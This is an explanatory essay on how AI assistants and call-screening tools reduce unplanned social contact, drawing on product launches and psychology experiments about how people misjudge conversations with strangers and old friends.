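# AI assistants that filter out friction and the loss of unchosen social contact

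## Friction, unchosen contact and AI assistants

An AI assistant is a general-purpose AI system that answers questions or acts for a user, for example by booking, buying or replying. People mostly use assistants to save effort, including the effort of dealing with other people. Some of those dealings have value that the user was not thinking of when handing over the task.

A parent who has just moved to a new town needs a kindergarten place for a child. Without an assistant, the parent might ask the woman next door which schools are good, ring two of them, visit one, and wait in a corridor beside another parent whose child is also about to start. The search takes most of a week, and much of it is tedious. With an assistant, the parent types in an address, a budget and working hours, and the software compares the schools and fills in the application. The child may well end up in the same classroom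 either way, but the parent who used the assistant has saved several evenings and has not met the neighbour or the other parent.

That parent never asked to avoid anyone, but would probably have turned down an offer of ten minutes' conversation with a stranger in a corridor. An assistant that does exactly what its user asks may therefore remove encounters that nobody would request but many people would have been glad of. Whether this happens often enough to matter depends on how such encounters usually turn out, how well people can predict that, and whether other contact replaces them.

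### Terms

Friction is the effort, delay or discomfort that a person meets in pursuing a goal, including when dealing with other people. Unchosen contact is interaction with someone the person did not choose or plan to meet, such as a neighbour, cashier or seatmate. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. Entering the same address three times on a form is friction without contact, while a chat with a cheerful neighbour on the stairs is contact with hardly any friction. A queue involves both, so a service that removes the wait also removes the chance to talk to other people in the queue.

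A weak tie is a relationship that involves little time, closeness or mutual help, such as one with an acquaintance. A strong tie, such as one with a partner or an old friend, involves a good deal of all three. Most unchosen contact creates no tie because the two people never meet again, but a few words with the same cashier every week can grow into a weak tie.

Social isolation means objectively having few relationships or little contact. Loneliness is the unpleasant feeling of having less connection than one wants. A person can live almost alone and feel content, or feel lonely in a busy office. Someone who hands over every errand to an AI assistant may therefore see fewer people each week without feeling lonelier, and a questionnaire about loneliness would miss the change.

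Displacement is the loss of human contact when a technology takes up the time for it or does the task that led to it. An evening spent talking to a chatbot takes time that could have been spent with other people. When an assistant does the kindergarten search, the parent loses the contact that came with searching, but may even end up with more free time for friends.

A stated preference is what a person says they want, in an instruction, a setting or a survey answer. An informed preference is what the same person would want if they knew how each option would turn out. Nobody can observe an informed preference directly, so researchers approximate it by asking people afterwards or by comparing what people predicted with what they then felt. An assistant works mainly from stated preferences and records of past choices, and those records don't show how the user would have liked things they never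 tried. A filter is any rule, derived from this material, by which an assistant lets some encounters happen and prevents others. A user can set a filter on purpose, for example by blocking calls from unknown numbers, or it can be a by-product, as when an assistant always picks the option with the fewest phone calls.

### Unplanned, unwanted and regretted contact

Whether an encounter was planned, whether the person wanted it and whether they will regret it are separate questions, though they are easy to confuse. Running into an old friend at a station is unplanned, but most people would have wanted it had they thought of it. Lunch with a difficult relative may be planned weeks ahead and stay unwanted throughout. Regret depends on how the encounter turns out, which nobody knows until it is over.

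Leaving planning aside, encounters fall into four groups according to how a person sees them before and after.

| | Valued afterwards | Regretted afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Wanted beforehand** | A dinner with an old friend goes as well as both had hoped | A long-awaited reunion ends in a quarrel |
| **Unwanted beforehand** | **The cell at issue:** a passenger would rather read, a seatmate starts talking, and the passenger is later glad of the conversation | A salesman at the front door will not leave |

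A user who tells an assistant to keep strangers away is probably thinking of salespeople. The instruction also covers seatmates, because the user doesn't want to talk to either when giving it.

Several things complicate the table. A person can be glad of an encounter without having an informed preference for it. The passenger may have enjoyed the conversation but would have enjoyed the novel more. People also come to accept whatever has happened to them, so they may overrate an encounter when asked about it afterwards. They may also underrate it, because some of the value comes late, as when the seatmate remembers the passenger months later and tells them about a job. Many encounters, such as a nod to a cashier, belong in neither column because they leave nothing to value or regret.

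The four cells also don't show how many encounters fall into each, or how much each encounter matters. For a person who is often harassed in public, one bad encounter can outweigh many pleasant ones, and a filter that blocks both kinds may be worthwhile. People commonly find that some unwanted encounters turn out well, but the case against filtering needs evidence that this happens often enough, and by a large enough margin, to outweigh the bad ones.

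### The argument for friction

*Against frictionless AI*, a comment by the psychologists Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht (2026), makes a general case for keeping some difficulty in life. It defines friction as "the experience of difficulty during goal pursuit", often accompanied by frustration and corrective feedback. It argues that friction helps people learn, gives them meaning and pleasure, and makes them better people, and that those who rely heavily on AI could lose much of this.

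Most of their evidence concerns work. People who struggle to retrieve and reorganise information understand it better and remember it longer. Adding effort to a task makes it feel more purposeful, even when the task is objectively pointless. People also ask as much money for their own mediocre prose as for more polished text that an AI composed. Finally, people claim to prefer ease, yet they consistently rate lives of effortful engagement as more desirable. This last finding comes close to showing the gap between stated and informed preferences, but it compares two opinions and does not test either against how people experience such lives.

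Zohar and colleagues propose that the benefit of friction follows an inverted U, rising up to a moderate level of friction and falling beyond it. Suppose that friction runs from 0 to 10 and that benefit peaks at 5 and falls equally on both sides. Reducing a task's friction from 9 to 5 would then help the user, but reducing it from 9 to 0 would leave them slightly worse off than before. Zohar and colleagues extrapolate this shape from research on effort and meaning to friction in general. They do not say where the peak lies for any particular activity, so the curve cannot be used to judge whether a given assistant removes too much friction.

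They similarly regard loneliness as a biological signal, like hunger or pain, that a person's relationships need attention. It pushes people to ring a friend after months of silence or accept an invitation they would normally decline. AI companions (chatbots that people use as friends or partners) may soothe the feeling and so remove the push to act.

This account fits practical assistants less well. Software that books a plumber does not comfort the user, so it leaves the signal of loneliness intact. If the software also reduces the user's contact with people, then on this theory the user should begin to feel lonely and look for company, which would correct some of the loss. It may not correct all of it, because feeling lonely does not show people which errand used to supply the missing contact, and someone with a close partner may never feel lonely while losing one acquaintance after another.

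Zohar and colleagues consider the objection that washing machines, power steering and spellcheckers also remove struggle, yet generally do more good than harm. They reply that AI takes over intellectual work, while earlier machines took over physical or clerical work, and that AI removes friction to an extreme degree. A washing machine removes tedium from which people learned little, whereas a chatbot lets a person go from an idea to a finished product without the useful difficulty in between.

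The point about intellectual work is not much help with everyday errands such as finding a kindergarten or disputing a bill, which are largely clerical. Much of what an assistant removes from them is tedium. The point about extremes applies better, since an assistant that handles the whole errand removes both the time on hold and the contact with a neighbour. Washing machines had a similar effect, because people who own one have no reason to sit in a launderette next to strangers. Anyone who worries about lost contact therefore has to ask whether older technologies also did social harm, and whether assistants, which work across so many kinds of errand at once, will do more.

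The social half of *Against frictionless AI* is about friends and romantic partners, who disagree, disappoint and need compromise, and about AI companions that do none of this. *In defense of social friction* (2026), a comment in *Science*, is likewise about sycophantic AI, meaning systems that agree too readily with their users. A chance encounter is different because the passenger on the train is not striving for anything, and any benefit of the conversation comes from the other person rather than from the passenger's effort. Showing that talking to a seatmate does anyone good therefore requires evidence about encounters, which experiments on effort cannot provide.

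Other writers apply the argument to everyday contact. MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI Can Help Us Live More Deliberately* argues that dealing with a grocery bagger face to face reminds a shopper not to get testy about a slow line, and that many such moments teach people compassion and self-control. Belonging Forum's *There's a High Cost to the Frictionless Customer Experience* introduces an article in which Kim Samuel discusses the retailers' case for robotic checkouts and AI customer service. The friction those retailers offer to remove is largely the trouble of dealing with human beings, and Samuel suggests that such inconvenient interactions may be necessary for a meaningful life. Both ideas are plausible, but the shopper in the slow line might equally learn to be ruder, and only observation can show which happens more.

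Zohar and colleagues also acknowledge that the balance differs between people. They think it would be cruel to deny an AI companion to an 85-year-old widow without family or friends, and they worry more about adolescents who are still learning how to form relationships. The effect of handing over errands probably differs between people too. An assistant that orders groceries for a housebound person may remove no encounters, because that person would not have gone to the shop anyway. A teenager who never has to telephone a stranger loses both social contact and practice at talking to people they don't know.

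### Assistants in late 2026

Until recently, chatbots could retrieve information to answer questions but did not act on it. In *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, Ortutay (2026) explains the change using email as an example. A chatbot helps to draft an email, while an agent can in theory receive a coworker's message, work out what the user might want to say, and send the reply.

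Meta launched its agent, Muse, in the United States in September 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, it can book travel, fill out forms and negotiate for the user, and keeps working after the user closes the app. It asks for approval before sending an email or making a purchase. Meta's examples include suggesting a dinner party menu and recalling the guests' dietary restrictions before the invitations go out, so an assistant can help people get together as well as reduce their contact with others.

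OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, in the same month. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that they browse the web, send emails and make purchases through accounts the user connects. On 2 December OpenAI extended them from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a Dot that watches apartment listings and another that helps to rearrange shifts at a volunteer event. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that when the journalist Casey Newton tried one, it turned down a radio show's request that clashed with Newton's schedule and answered a bookkeeper's questions. In both cases a person had contacted Newton and the Dot handled the exchange.

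Far more people ask assistants questions than send them on errands. ChatGPT has over 1.2 billion weekly users, more than 100 million of whom pay, according to DoNews' report on an OpenAI briefing, *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Dots come only with paid plans, so only a small share of these users can have them. Muse is free for most purposes, and Meta's chief executive told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts by 21 October (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). These are the companies' own counts of users and accounts, and they do not measure how many errands people hand over or how many conversations with other people those errands would have involved.

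The agents have quickly become better at errands. OpenAI measures this with LifeVal, a set of 169 everyday tasks. Park (2026), in *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크*, gives average scores of 49.3% for GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and 80.6% for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026). Most of the gain had come by March. The scores may include partial credit, so GPT-6 Astra may have fully completed fewer than four in five tasks. Yang (2026), in *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准*, reports a score of 93.1% on one of the tasks, finding a kindergarten after a move.

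OpenAI chose the tasks partly by asking a demographically representative sample of 3,995 people how much they would want a personal assistant's help with each. It then used the results to decide what to improve, so the models' progress follows people's stated preferences about which chores to hand over. OpenAI has not published the scoring rules, so outsiders cannot tell whether a kindergarten search that put the parent in touch with another family would score higher than one that did not.

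## How an assistant removes encounters

An assistant can remove encounters by answering a question that its user would have asked another person, or by running an errand that would have taken the user around other people. It can also screen people who try to reach the user, choose whom the user meets and where and when the user goes, and write or conduct conversations in the user's place. Some of these uses are already routine, while others exist mainly in trials.

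### Answering a question

Someone cooking an aunt's bean soup asks an assistant how long to soak the beans. The assistant answers in seconds, so the cook does not call the aunt. The aunt misses the conversation too, including whatever else the two would have talked about.

The best-documented cases come from offices. At Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, engineers on one team used to take questions about a piece of code to the person who wrote it. According to Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026), the team's norm is now "Ask Claude first". The team still wants human specialists for legal and security matters.

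Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. One employee reported asking far more questions than before and sending 80 to 90% of them to Claude. Colleagues could still get as many questions as before if such a person now asks five times as many and sends 80% of them to Claude. About half the employees reported no change in how their teams worked together. Others noticed a change, including a senior engineer who was sad that junior staff came with questions less often, but thought they now got better answers and learned faster. These were volunteers at an AI company, answering their employer under their own names, so other workplaces may differ.

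Outside such companies, most of the evidence is about what people say they do or would do. In *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026), Chow, Deng and colleagues ran an experiment in which knowledge workers imagined work situations. The workers were less inclined to ask colleagues for help when the situation had them using AI. Among the physics students in *Skepticism vs. Convenience* (2026), 42% felt more comfortable getting help from a language model than from teachers, and 38% did not. When the comparison was with classmates, 38% felt more comfortable with the model and 40% did not.

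Some of the lost encounters were unpleasant. The mothers in *Avoiding Social Judgment, Seeking Privacy* (2026) had moved parenting questions from Facebook groups to chatbots. They liked getting an immediate answer at any hour, and they had sometimes felt ignored or judged in the groups. The other group members lose a question they might have enjoyed answering or learned from.

In *Stop Letting AI Run Your Social Life*, Haupt quotes the cyberpsychologist Rachel Wood, who believes that conversations with neighbours and in clubs and faith communities are being "rerouted into chatbots". Nobody has counted these conversations. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) point out in *The social consequences of AI delegation* that most studies of people who consult AI about health, law or money measure intentions or self-reported use. People clearly ask assistants a great many questions, but nobody knows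 how many of those they would otherwise have asked a person.

### Running an errand

A car owner who wants a price for new brakes can have Google call garages. Google's *More advanced AI capabilities are coming to Search* introduced the service as a way to get prices "without you needing to pick up the phone". The user fills in a form, Google calls several nearby garages using an automated voice, and the quotes arrive by email after about half an hour. The service also covers hair salons, pet groomers and driving schools. In November, Google (2025) described a similar feature for American shoppers, which calls local shops to ask whether a toy or an electronic device is in stock.

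Google says its price service does not make bookings, so the car owner may still speak to the garage that gets the job. The owner no longer speaks to the other garages, which get calls from a machine instead. Their staff may get more calls than before, because a single request sets off several. Search Engine Journal quotes Srinivasan, a Google executive, as saying that the company tries not to call merchants too often.

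OpenAI's Dots can handle more of an errand. In one of OpenAI's examples, a Dot finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Without a Dot, the customer might have gone to the service desk, but more likely would never have noticed the discount, in which case the Dot removes no encounter.

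Older technology had already removed human contact from many errands. Cox (2023), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Make Us Lonelier?*, listed online shopping, library loans without a librarian, and phones that replace asking for directions. An assistant therefore removes little further contact when it orders from an online shop, but more when it handles errands that until now required a phone call or a visit. Google's calling features are generally available in the United States, but it is unclear how many people use them.

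### Screening calls, messages and invitations

iPhone owners can choose among three settings for calls from numbers they have not saved, as Apple's *Manage unknown callers on iPhone* sets out. "Never" lets the calls ring as usual, and "Silence" sends them to voicemail. With "Ask Reason for Calling", the phone asks callers why they are calling before it rings. The owner reads a transcript of the reply and decides whether to pick up. Wealthy executives long had human assistants do this for them, as Small (2026), in *Why Billionaires and VCs Are Annoyed by Apple's Latest iPhone Feature*, observes, and some of them now struggle to reach one another.

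*Make unknown callers explain why they're calling* (Knutsson, 2026) reports that Google Pixel and Samsung Galaxy phones also offer call screening. Convoso's *The Rise of Consumer Call Screening* reports that about 10% of outbound calls were screened in January 2026. Convoso sells software to businesses that make outbound calls, so its figure covers sales calls and the like. The share could be quite different for personal calls, such as a neighbour ringing about a parcel.

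The user is probably happy to miss most of the callers an assistant turns away. The rest might include that neighbour, who got the number from a friend and hangs up on hearing an automated voice. Screening also hurts opinion pollsters. Yet people avoided unknown callers long before phones could screen them. In NOTUS's *Apple's New iOS Update Could Further Damage an Already Struggling Polling Industry*, Franklin, who runs the Marquette poll in Wisconsin, recalls that about 99% of its cold calls went unanswered. Of the people who picked up, 35 to 45% agreed to an interview, or about 40 interviews from 10,000 calls. Where people already ignore nearly every unknown number, screening can remove few conversations. It may even add some, because a caller who gives a good reason can reach an owner who would otherwise have let the phone ring.

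Assistants that screen messages and invitations are at an earlier stage. They need access to the user's mail and calendar, like the Dot that declined a radio request for Casey Newton. If Newton had replied himself, the two sides might have agreed on another date.

### Choosing people, places and times

In March 2026, Google began offering Ask Maps in the United States and India. The feature answers spoken or typed questions about places. Google's *How we're reimagining Maps with Gemini* includes a sample question about where to charge a dying phone "without having to wait in a long line for coffee". A user who follows the answer doesn't meet the barista or the other people in line.

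When an assistant chooses a place for a user, it usually replaces one set of encounters with another. Someone sent to a different restaurant meets a different waiter. Contact falls only when the assistant favours options that involve fewer people, such as the shortest wait, home delivery or the quietest hour to shop. Users often want those things, so an assistant can reduce contact without being told to avoid people.

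Ask Maps also draws on places the user has searched for or saved, so it may keep sending a vegan to vegan restaurants. The vegan would meet as many people as before, but a narrower range of them. Assistants are also starting to decide when people do things, since Dots can schedule meetings and arrange travel, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Apart from dating apps, which rank possible partners, software mostly does not yet choose whom people spend time with.

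### Writing or holding the conversation

A user who doesn't feel like going out tells the assistant to decline a friend's invitation nicely. The friend still hears from the user, but the two don't have the slightly awkward phone call in which they might have settled on another evening.

People already use AI to write apologies and breakup texts, Haupt reports. Shirky (2026), in *Students Are Skipping the Hardest Part of Growing Up*, calls using AI to make dealing with people less demanding "emotional offloading". Shirky, a vice provost at New York University, describes students who use it to avoid an unscripted conversation with a professor. At the University of Illinois, students who had cheated in a course wrote their apologies with AI, and their professors could no longer tell from the wording whether anyone was sorry. The dating app Hinge reports that many of its younger users check messages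 with AI before sending them. Shirky's examples show that people do these things, but not how often.

If both people have assistants, they may not need to talk at all. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, an experiment from December 2025, Claude asked employees in the San Francisco office what they wanted to sell and buy. For a week, agents with $100 each advertised and haggled on the employees' behalf, closing 186 deals. The employees didn't bargain with one another, but they still met to hand over items such as a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. Some of them would presumably never have tried to sell these things themselves, so the experiment may have led to more meetings than it prevented.

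Assistants that talk to each other on behalf of friends are still mostly hypothetical. In *Social Media Clones*, Liu, Shirvani and colleagues (2025) showed 32 social media users designs for software that imitates a person using that person's own data. One design declined invitations, another liked and commented on friends' posts, and a third let the clones of several people hold a discussion. The interviewees thought clones would be convenient but could threaten authenticity and make people online trust one another less. Such distrust would also affect people who never use a clone, because their friends could not be sure they had written a kind comment themselves.

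### Chosen removals and side effects

A user who chooses to silence unknown callers can find that choice in the settings and reverse it. An iPhone can also list missed calls from unknown numbers separately, where the user may find a call from a neighbour whose number isn't saved. However, Samsung warns that if its AI answers a call from an unregistered number and the caller hangs up, the call appears in the call list but the user gets no missed-call notification.

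When a user asks an assistant about the beans in a soup instead of calling an aunt, the lost call is a side effect of the request. Phone settings can't show this loss because they control events the software can detect, such as incoming calls, and a call the user never makes leaves no record. The assistant has no information that the user would otherwise have called the aunt, and the user may not think of her either when an answer is seconds away. A user who checked every setting on the phone would find only the rules for screening calls.

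The same request can be of either kind, depending on the motive. Someone might have Google call the garages to save half an hour, or because they hate talking on the phone. Some Anthropic employees were similarly glad not to take up a colleague's time.

### How assistants add contact

Newton estimated that the Dot did about two hours of work for 15 minutes of effort, which leaves an hour and three quarters for other things, including friends. It is unclear how much of that time goes to people. Anthropic could not tell what its employees did with the time they saved, but the employees estimated that nobody would otherwise have done 27% of their work with Claude, so some of the saved time probably went into more work. One engineer, however, said that a process of building things and scheduling meetings that used to take a couple of weeks could become a session of a couple of hours, with colleagues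 in the room to comment.

An assistant can also bring about a meeting directly. Another of Google's sample questions for Ask Maps is about a table for four at a spot convenient for both the user and friends coming from another part of town. Shirky describes a teenager who used AI to rehearse a difficult conversation with a friend because she did not want to sound rude. If she would otherwise have kept quiet, the AI helped bring that conversation about. In each case the user already had someone in mind. It is harder to request contact with people the user would not have thought of, although some developers are building assistants to introduce strangers.

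### An invented day

Carla, an invented office administrator, uses an assistant for everything described above, including the things few people can do yet. In the morning she asks it about her aunt's soup, and at work she asks it about a spreadsheet that a colleague could have explained. It rings three garages, and she speaks only to the cheapest. It gets her a refund that she would otherwise have gone to a shop for. Her phone screens two salespeople and a neighbour, who all hang up. On the way home she charges the phone at a spot without a café queue. In the evening the assistant turns down a friend's invitation and haggles with a stranger's assistant over a bicycle.

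| How the encounter was lost | People Carla did not talk to | Encounters | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered questions | Aunt, colleague | 2 | 18 |
| Errands | Two garages, shop assistant | 3 | 11 |
| Screening | Two salespeople, neighbour | 3 | 5 |
| Choice of place | Barista | 1 | 1 |
| Written or conducted conversations | Friend, bicycle seller | 2 | 10 |
| **Total** | | **11** | **45** |

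The numbers are illustrative and hold only if Carla would have turned to a person each time. If she would have looked up the soup in a cookbook and the spreadsheet problem in a search engine, the total falls to nine encounters and 27 minutes. Only the three screened calls could show up in her settings or call list, and she was glad to miss two of them.

Suppose the assistant also finds an evening and a restaurant for Carla to have a two-hour dinner with two old friends, which the three had failed to arrange for months. She has then lost 11 encounters totalling 45 minutes of conversation and gained one lasting 120 minutes. Whether she is better off depends on how much a few words with a neighbour or a colleague are worth compared with an evening with old friends.

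## How well people judge an encounter in advance

People who pass up a conversation are acting on a prediction of how it would have gone. In *A Little More Social*, the psychologist Epley (2026) treats social contact as a choice, like exercising or eating junk food, and asks whether people choose wisely. Researchers test this by having people predict how a conversation will feel and then rate it afterwards. If the ratings are reliably higher than the predictions, people will ask for too little contact, and an assistant that follows their stated preferences will repeat the mistake.

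### Strangers on trains

Epley and Schroeder published the best-known of these experiments in 2014. They asked some commuters on Chicago trains and buses to talk to a stranger, others to sit alone, and others to travel as they normally did. Those who talked had the most pleasant journeys. Other commuters, who only imagined the three journeys, expected talking to be the least pleasant. Participants also expected about 40% of strangers to be willing to talk. Everyone they approached was willing, according to Chicago Booth's *Nicholas Epley Partners With BBC to Replicate Groundbreaking Study*.

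One group of Chicago commuters made predictions and a different group had the conversations, so nobody could compare a person's forecast with their own journey. Schroeder, Lyons and Epley (2022) made that comparison in *Hello, stranger*, with commuters travelling into and out of London. They recruited 466 people at four stations by offering a £10 coffee voucher, and 383 completed the study. Each commuter was randomly assigned one of the three tasks, predicted on the platform how the journey would go, and rated it afterwards. The scale ran from -3 to 3, with 0 for a normal commute, and combined happiness, sadness (reversed) and pleasantness.

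| Task | Predicted | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk to a stranger | 0.73 | 0.89 | +0.16 |
| Sit alone | 0.40 | 0.35 | -0.05 |
| Travel as usual | 0.19 | 0.41 | +0.22 |

People who talked scored 0.54 points higher than those who sat alone, about half a standard deviation (a measure of how much people differ on a scale). They also felt they had learned more, and they got as much done as the others. The benefit of talking therefore also appeared in a city with a reputation for reserve.

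The evidence for this misjudgment was much weaker in London. Commuters there correctly expected talking to be the best of the three options. They underrated it slightly, but people who travelled as usual underrated their journeys by a little more. Commuters were almost exactly right about the advantage of talking over a normal journey, predicting 0.54 points when the real difference was 0.48.

Schroeder and colleagues traced the difference from Chicago to an accident. They had used an early draft of the instructions, which asked people to imagine having a conversation, whereas the Chicago commuters had imagined trying to have one. In a second experiment, 148 London commuters imagined one or the other. They expected a rating of 1.00 if they succeeded in talking to someone and 0.48 if they tried to. The prospect of approaching someone and risking a snub put them off, but they still did not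 expect trying to be worse than sitting alone, which they put at about 0.2. The University of Chicago, introducing Epley's book, describes people's beliefs about social contact as often "precisely backwards", a description that fits the Chicago commuters but not the Londoners.

Only 14% of the Londoners regularly talked to other passengers, which is odd if they knew that talking would be pleasant. A good conversation made them somewhat more inclined to talk again. On a scale from 0 to 4, those asked to talk put their chance of talking to someone the next day at 1.46, compared with 0.58 among those who had travelled as usual. Both figures are below the midpoint, so even people who had just enjoyed a conversation mostly did not plan another.

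### More personal conversations

People's predictions are less accurate when the conversation is more personal. Kardas, Kumar and Epley (2021), in *Overly Shallow*, paired up 50 financial executives who had not met before and gave them ten minutes to discuss four questions, one of which was about a time they had cried in front of another person. On scales from 0 to 10, the executives overestimated how awkward they would feel by about three points and underestimated how happy they would be with the conversation by about two and a half.

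In another of their experiments, 89 pairs of master's students discussed either small matters, such as haircuts and Halloween, or questions like those the executives had faced. The students expected the personal questions to be about 3.8 points more awkward than the small talk, but the actual difference was about 1.4. Wald and colleagues (2024) report that people also expected discussions of political disagreements to go worse than they did.

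However, students reported slightly more loneliness after the personal questions than after small talk (1.82 compared with 1.65 on a scale from 1 to 3). Kardas and colleagues suspect that the questions about crying and embarrassment brought back bad memories, and they dropped the loneliness measure from later experiments. A conversation can evidently go better than people expected and still leave them feeling worse in another way.

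Sandstrom and Boothby (2020), in *Why do people avoid talking to strangers*, pooled seven studies with 2,304 participants, who were mostly too pessimistic about talking to strangers, though the size of the error depended on the setting. Before a five-minute conversation in a laboratory, students' worry that they would not enjoy it averaged 3.32 on a five-point scale, while their experience afterwards averaged 1.86. Their partner, however, was working for the researchers and had every reason to be friendly. In a setting closer to ordinary life, other students spent a week approaching strangers of their own choosing, and their average fell only from 2.95 to 2.62, an error less than a quarter as large.

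### Old friends, encouragement and practice

People hesitate to approach old friends as well as strangers. Aknin and Sandstrom (2024), in *People are surprisingly hesitant to reach out to old friends*, found that 91% of 441 Canadian students had lost touch with a friend they cared about. Those students rated their willingness to get in touch right away at only 3.3 out of 7. Their main worries were that the friend might not want to hear from them and that it would be awkward after so long. A separate group of young adults was much keener to hear from an old friend (4.9) than to write to one (3.5).

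People might not act as ratings like these suggest, so Aknin and Sandstrom also tested whether people would send a message. They asked 453 adults to think of someone they would be happy to hear from again, who would probably welcome a message, and whose contact details they had. The participants spent two minutes writing a greeting and then had another minute to send it. Only 28% reported sending it. Some participants had read a prompt to consider how much they would appreciate such a note themselves, and others a prompt to ignore second thoughts, but neither prompt made a reliable difference.

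In a further experiment with 604 people, Aknin and Sandstrom tried to correct the misjudgment directly. They told one group that, according to research, a friend would probably appreciate a short message even more than they expected, and that the friend would not have to reply. In that group, 35% sent their friend a message, compared with 42% of people who had instead spent two minutes describing a typical day. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the information helped.

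A little practice did help. In the last experiment, 194 people on a British campus spent three minutes either messaging current friends or browsing social media. Aknin and Sandstrom then encouraged all of them to write to an old friend, and 53% of those who had been messaging did so, compared with 31% of those who had been browsing. Practice may have made the task less daunting, or people who already had their messages open, with a reply or two coming in, may have just carried on.

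Aknin and Sandstrom took the idea from an exercise in talking to strangers. Sandstrom, Boothby and Cooney (2022) note in *Talking to strangers* that earlier attempts to persuade people that their worries were exaggerated had failed. Their participants played a scavenger hunt for a week. Every day, some had to find and talk to a stranger of a given kind, while others only had to observe one. By the end, the talkers worried less about rejection and felt more confident that they could start a conversation and keep it going. These changes lasted for at least a week after the game, and there were early signs that the talkers also started more conversations. Nobody has shown that the effect lasts for months. The researchers say they share the instinct to avoid strangers, in a passage quoted in PsyPost's *Psychology researchers find that a simple talking-to-strangers intervention is surprisingly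 effective* (2022).

### Why forecasts go wrong

The best-supported explanation is that people doubt whether anyone wants to talk to them. The London commuters guessed that only a quarter of their fellow passengers would be willing to talk. In Kardas and colleagues' study, the executives underestimated their partner's interest by about three and a half points out of ten. People's predictions were more accurate with friends and family, whose interest they could take for granted. Schemes that give a badge or wristband to people who are willing to talk are based on the same reasoning.

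Doubt of this kind tends to confirm itself, because when all the passengers think the others want to be left alone, nobody speaks, and they take the silence as proof. Phones and headphones add to the impression. One London commuter saw everyone with earphones in, "chickened out" of talking, and felt frustrated and sad about it. Those who failed to carry out the task mostly had not found anyone who seemed suitable to approach, rather than having been refused.

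Doubt about others' interest explains only part of the silence. On a scale from 1 to 7, the London commuters rated their own interest in talking at only 2.57, slightly above the 2.28 they gave their fellow passengers. People also sometimes overestimate others. When Aknin and Sandstrom asked people to guess how many participants would write to an old friend, they said 57%, about twice the true share. Someone who believes that friends readily get in touch may take a friend's silence as a lack of interest and wait too.

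Fear of awkwardness is a separate cause. A student who hovers in a doorway while others chat may imagine that they will ignore her or that she will say the wrong thing. According to Morrison's *Flipping the script on loneliness*, the psychologist Jamil Zaki calls such imagined dangers "social shark attacks". London commuters expected starting a conversation to be harder than ending one. The longer a conversation lasted, the more they had underestimated how enjoyable it would be. The pleasure therefore seems to come later than people think, so someone who pictures only the opening sentences leaves out most of what makes the conversation worthwhile.

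Finally, people who avoid conversations have little experience to learn from. Epley and Schroeder found that Chicago taxi passengers who usually talked to their drivers expected to enjoy it, while those who rarely did expected to prefer silence. Both groups had a more pleasant ride when they talked, so the quiet passengers were wrong about which they would enjoy more.

### Weaknesses of the experiments

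In all these studies, a researcher asked people to start the conversation. Being asked gives shy people an excuse to speak that they lack in ordinary life, and it may also make people talk at moments they would not have chosen. The London commuters could still choose whom to approach, and presumably chose people who looked friendly and unoccupied. Their ratings therefore do not measure how pleasant it would be to talk to whoever happened to sit next to them.

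On hearing their task, 11% of commuters assigned to talk left the study, compared with 1% of those assigned to sit alone. The people who left may have been those who would have enjoyed talking least. But even if all of them had rated the journey at -1, the average for talking would have fallen only to about 0.7, still above the averages for the other two tasks. The analysis also included the 22% who stayed in the talking group but did not talk, which if anything makes the benefit look smaller.

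Participants may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In Chicago, Epley and Schroeder asked people to try to make a connection, which suggests that the conversation should go well. Schroeder and colleagues say that in London they asked people simply to talk, but the instruction card still told them to get to know the other person a little. Such hints would probably raise predictions as well as later ratings, so they are a greater problem for the claim that talking is pleasant than for the claim that people underestimate how pleasant it will be.

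Evidence from everyday life is less favourable. Quoidbach and colleagues repeatedly asked people how happy they were and whom they were with, and people in the company of strangers were less happy than they had been at the previous check. Schroeder and colleagues object that many of those people may have been near strangers without talking to them, for instance in a doctor's waiting room. The objection is fair, but in-person errands often involve that kind of waiting, and the experiments provide little evidence for the benefits of standing in a queue with strangers without talking to them.

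Most of the studies measured how people felt within minutes of the conversation, so they would miss any later benefits or drawbacks. In Chicago Booth's *Mom was wrong*, Epley acknowledges that strangers on a train may not bring the long-term benefits that friends do. The British Psychological Society suggests that regular commuters keep quiet because they fear having to talk to the same person every day. Someone with that worry might correctly expect to enjoy today's chat and still have a good reason to avoid it.

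The London study also surveyed only one person in each conversation. The other passenger had not volunteered for the study, and a polite reply shows that someone is willing to talk, but not that they enjoy it. Other experiments partly fill this gap. In Chicago, people in a laboratory waiting room reported positive experiences whether they spoke to another participant or were spoken to. In Kardas and colleagues' experiments, both partners gave ratings, though both knew that a conversation was coming. None of these studies shows how a tired passenger who is reading feels about being interrupted.

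Individual experiences varied around these averages. Among the Londoners asked to talk, the mean rating was 0.89 with an SD of 0.98. If the ratings followed a bell curve, just under one in five had a worse journey than normal, compared with just over a third of those who sat alone. In *Nervous about talking to strangers*, Sandstrom (2023) describes a similar mix in her own experience, with loads of pleasant chats and a few awkward ones.

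In London, extraverts and introverts misjudged their conversations to about the same degree, because more extraverted people enjoyed them more but had also expected to. Kardas and colleagues also found no consistent link between personality and misjudgment. An introvert is therefore probably right to expect to enjoy a chat less than an extravert would, even if both would enjoy it more than they expect.

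The effect of culture is harder to assess because most participants lived in the United States, Britain or Canada. Kardas and colleagues found the same errors among business students from around the world, but students on an international business degree are hardly typical of their countries. People may make smaller errors where they routinely talk to strangers, because they have more experience to learn from. Even between Chicago and London, the main prediction was reversed.

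### When avoidance is sound

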